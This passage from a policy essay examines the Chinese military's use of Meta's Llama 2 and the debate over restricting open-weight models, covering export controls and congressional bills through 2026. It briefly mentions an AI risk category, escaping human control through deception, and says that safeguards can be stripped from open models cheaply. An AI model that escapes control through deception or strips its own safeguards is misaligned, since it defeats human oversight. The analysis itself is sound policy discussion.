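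It is less certain how much Llama 2 helped. The only measured benefit is a higher reward score in simulation. There is no sign that either the jamming system or ChatBIT has entered service, so Cheung goes beyond his evidence when he concludes that Chinese adaptations of Llama are "improving the country's national defense capabilities". AVIC may also have gained practice in connecting an LLM to a jamming simulator, which its engineers could later apply to a better model. But they could have practised on almost any capable model, so the value of Meta's release depends heavily on which other models were available.

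### Arguments for restriction

Cheung calls Meta's licence terms "paper tigers", because nobody can hold the PLA to them, and criticises releasing technology on trust. He wants stronger oversight but does not say what form it should take. A licence does little to restrict use once the files are in Chengdu, so effective oversight would have to come before publication, from Meta or the government.

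Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had already introduced a bill, the ENFORCE Act, that might have provided it. After the Reuters story, he said the act was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands". *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes his statement but opposes such restrictions.

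American export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. Anyone in the world can download a file from a public website, so requiring a licence to export a model's weights could amount to a ban on publishing them. The *ENFORCE Act* (2024), as archived by AGORA, would have allowed such requirements for "covered" AI systems and explicitly counted weights as part of a system.

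Until the Commerce Department wrote a lasting definition, for which it had a year, a covered system was one that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security. The bill listed three examples:

- making it much easier to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically in cyberattacks
- escaping human control through deception.

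The definition included any system that someone "could foreseeably" modify to do these things, even if the developer had added safeguards. That wording fits open-weight models closely, because users can remove their safeguards.

Even so, the act would almost certainly not have stopped AVIC. According to the sponsors' summary in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill*, the act gave the department no authority over existing systems, and Llama 2 had been public for ten months when McCaul introduced the bill in May 2024. The three examples were not exhaustive, but they did not include jamming, and it would have been hard to argue that a model as weak as Llama 2 posed a serious risk to national security.

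McCaul's description of the bill also changed. In May he said it would let the department control closed systems without "affecting open-source models", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*. In November he presented it as the answer to Chinese use of an open-weight model. The bill's text fits the November description better. Civil-liberties and open-technology groups had read the bill that way from the start and warned in a letter published by the ACLU (2024) that the department could "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems.

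The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Arguments against restriction

The CNAS commentary, which Just Security published in full, argues that China already had several models as good as the American ones, so its use of the first Llama, "ancient by AI standards", was no threat. It also argues that other countries would build on Chinese models if the United States held back its open ones. The commentary adds that Chinese companies can copy abilities from closed models too, by training their own models on the closed models' answers, a technique called distillation. Alibaba's Qwen sometimes identified itself to users as Claude, a closed model from the American company Anthropic.

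The commentary discusses the models available in November 2024, but the AVIC researchers must have chosen theirs months earlier. They would have had fewer alternatives when Llama 2 came out in July 2023, but Alibaba released its first Qwen weights that August and a version slightly larger than the biggest Llama 2 that November. Chinese alternatives therefore existed for most of the period when the researchers could have done the work. They may have preferred Llama 2 because it was familiar and had plenty of supporting software, which would make it convenient rather than necessary. Some of the alternatives also drew on Meta's work. The Chinese company 01.AI, for example, used Llama's architecture for its Yi models but trained the weights itself.

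William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), doubted that any restriction could work. "Can you keep them (China) out of the cookie jar? No," he told Pomfret and Pang. He said China's best scientists collaborate too closely with America's to be excluded. CSET had found 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general AI.

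This argument applies better to ideas than to weights. A visiting scientist can take home a training method, but not the 140-gigabyte file of a model that its developer keeps on secure servers. Hannas gives a good reason to expect that China would build strong models of its own, which makes substitutes more likely, but he does not show that Meta would have been unable to keep this model from AVIC.

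Pentagon spokesman John Supple told Reuters that open-source models had benefits and drawbacks, and that the department would "continue to closely monitor and assess competitors' capabilities".

### A limit that depends on capability

*China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024), from the Foundation for American Innovation, another Washington think tank, takes a position between the two sides. It treats the Llama case as minor because a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2.5, already rivalled the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on most tests, though it overstates the case by describing ChatBIT as deployed. It argues that Meta's promise to keep publishing bigger and better models matters more. It predicts that the drawbacks of open weights will outweigh the benefits at some level of capability, most likely when models can substantially help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It therefore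 speaks favourably of the ENFORCE Act and criticises Meta for lobbying against it.

The essay also predicted that America's lead would grow as export controls on advanced chips took effect. A growing lead would make restrictions more valuable, because China would have no equivalent of the models that American companies held back. So far the prediction looks wrong. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE, independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, behind only the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

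### What Chinese military users chose next

The PLA was already asking for Chinese models when the AVIC paper appeared in October 2024. In a procurement notice that month, it sought GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu to run on a military office network, where staff could adapt them. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports this, citing an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives.

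DeepSeek became especially popular in 2025. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that the PLA had sought tools based on its models in dozens of procurement documents within six months. A senior figure at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft design institute, who had helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said that year that his team used DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. Experts at the Chengdu institute, where the jamming paper was probably written, wrote in support of adopting it. Researchers at a PLA university considered it particularly useful for electronic warfare, where they said it could combine radar, satellite and drone data to show commanders which signals were in use around them.

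The Jamestown article also reports that some Chinese experts found that DeepSeek's V3 model gave unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively, and that tests had used too few cases. The article's technical details need some care. For example, it calls V3 more compact than DeepSeek's R1, but both have 671 billion parameters.

Other reviews of Chinese documents agree on the general direction:

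- Recorded Future judged in June 2025 that the PLA and the defence industry had very likely adapted both foreign models, including Meta's, and domestic ones.
- Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported.
- Two CSET researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, reviewed thousands of AI-related PLA documents from three years and found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others.

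None of them gives a comparable figure for Llama, so they cannot show how far its use fell. A search for DeepSeek will find records that mention it, however widely other models are used. The procurement documents also record only what units wanted to buy, so they can miss research teams like AVIC's, which can download a model without issuing a tender.

The model names in these documents can also be misleading. McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that in May 2025 asked for sixteen Nvidia chips to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. DeepSeek's only 70-billion-parameter model at the time was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek had trained further on answers from its R1 model. If that is what the laboratory meant, a count of models by company would record a Chinese model when the PLA wanted to run one built from Meta's weights.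 DeepSeek's own alternative was several times larger and needed much more hardware. Llama may therefore have remained useful to the PLA because of its convenient size, even after it stopped being the best model available.

Military researchers have also used closed American models. Those in Baptista's July 2026 report trained their own systems by distilling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to MyJoyOnline, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a system that monitors social media. Anthropic replied that it does not offer Claude commercially in China or to firms under Beijing's control, and that it monitors for violations. CNAS was right that keeping weights secret does not prevent all military use, but secrecy does let the developer block the users it finds.

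### Llama 2 and stronger models

Releasing a model helps a foreign military only to the extent that the model is better than the best one it could otherwise get. Suppose the jamming agent scored 100 on its own, 128 with Llama 2 and 125 with a Chinese model. Llama 2 would have improved the score by 28 points, but Meta's decision to release it would have given AVIC only 3 points more than it could have got with the Chinese model. The real figures are unknown because nobody has published such a comparison. Still, the task did not demand an exceptional model, so a similar Chinese one would probably have performed almost as well.

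Releasing a model's weights carries more risk when no substitute exists. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China relay this in their report and add that users can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, also called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

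If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, the PLA could have had that ability five months sooner. Five months could matter a great deal for cyberattacks, because defenders need the time to repair the flaws that such a model finds. It would hardly matter for a jamming experiment that ran on a model more than a year old, so the AVIC case is little help in deciding whether a developer should publish a model that is well ahead of China's best.

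Chinese substitutes also depend partly on the United States. The House committees attribute much of China's progress to distillation from American models. McFaul and Bresnick note that Chinese companies trained many of the models the PLA wants, including DeepSeek's, on American-designed chips. They conclude that limits on chips would slow the PLA's use of AI. Such limits could make the substitutes worse, which a ban on publishing American weights would not do.

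### Export controls since 2025

The Biden administration issued the first American export controls on model weights in January 2025, in its last days. They covered the weights of certain closed models but exempted published ones, a gap that *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises. The rule also applied only to models whose training took at least 10²⁶ calculations. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each token, training the largest Llama 2 took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8 × 10²³. That is less than a hundredth of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered Llama 2 even without the exemption. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

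In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that the government had lifted the controls by 9 July. The episode showed how disruptive a control can be, but also that it can take effect at once when the developer runs the model itself, unlike Meta with Llama 2. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right points in the supply chain.

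### The 2026 industry letter

Kimi K3 reopened the debate in Washington over restricting open-weight models. On 24 July, eight days after the model's release, 25 companies, investors and other organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and IBM, published an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

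The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose a ban because defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and because outside researchers can find flaws in open models. They also argue that open models lower costs and stop customers from depending on one supplier. They ask lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to treat distillation as a normal technique unless someone uses it unlawfully.

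The letter never mentions China or foreign military use, so it does not answer Cheung. Its argument about defenders is also specific to cybersecurity. A software company can use an open model to find and fix flaws in its own software, but publishing Llama 2 does not similarly help an American radar operator when AVIC uses the model to train a jammer. Many signatories also have a commercial interest, because they sell chips or computing services or want cheap models for their own products. DoorDash, a later signatory, is one of three companies that the House committees questioned about their use of Chinese models.

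As the debate continued in August, an article in Just Security explained that opponents feared users would adapt open models for harmful purposes and that safeguards would disappear once weights were public. Another Just Security article, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposed testing every model, American or Chinese, for risks such as help with cyberattacks and bioweapons, and making access to the American market depend on the results. That could protect American users, but it would not affect a Chinese aircraft maker using a Chinese model at home.

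By then much of Washington's concern had shifted from China's use of American open-weight models to the use of Chinese ones in the United States. As of October, the United States had no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models and relied on procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The House committees' first group of recommendations, in November, was to build an American alternative. War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) reports that Chinese models grew from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% a year later. CNAS had warned that restricting American open models would hand China the market. China gained much of it without those restrictions, which suggests that price and quality mattered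 more, though a ban could well have sped up the shift.

China may also become less open with its models. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls that could cover them. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply, not that it is about to. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. Such controls would hurt foreign users, but AVIC could presumably still get the models within China.

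### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on advanced AI that were under discussion in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before any release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and a Republican, would have government staff test models inside the companies, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

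Any of these could stop an American company from publishing the weights of a dangerous new model. The restriction would depend on what the model can do, which is close to what the Foundation for American Innovation essay proposed. A model like Llama 2 would be far too weak to be restricted.

A licensing system might also face a challenge in court. It is unclear whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers model weights, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free speech protections into any licensing law. Industry opposition also continues. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the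 sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill in the next one, where Democrats will hold the majority.
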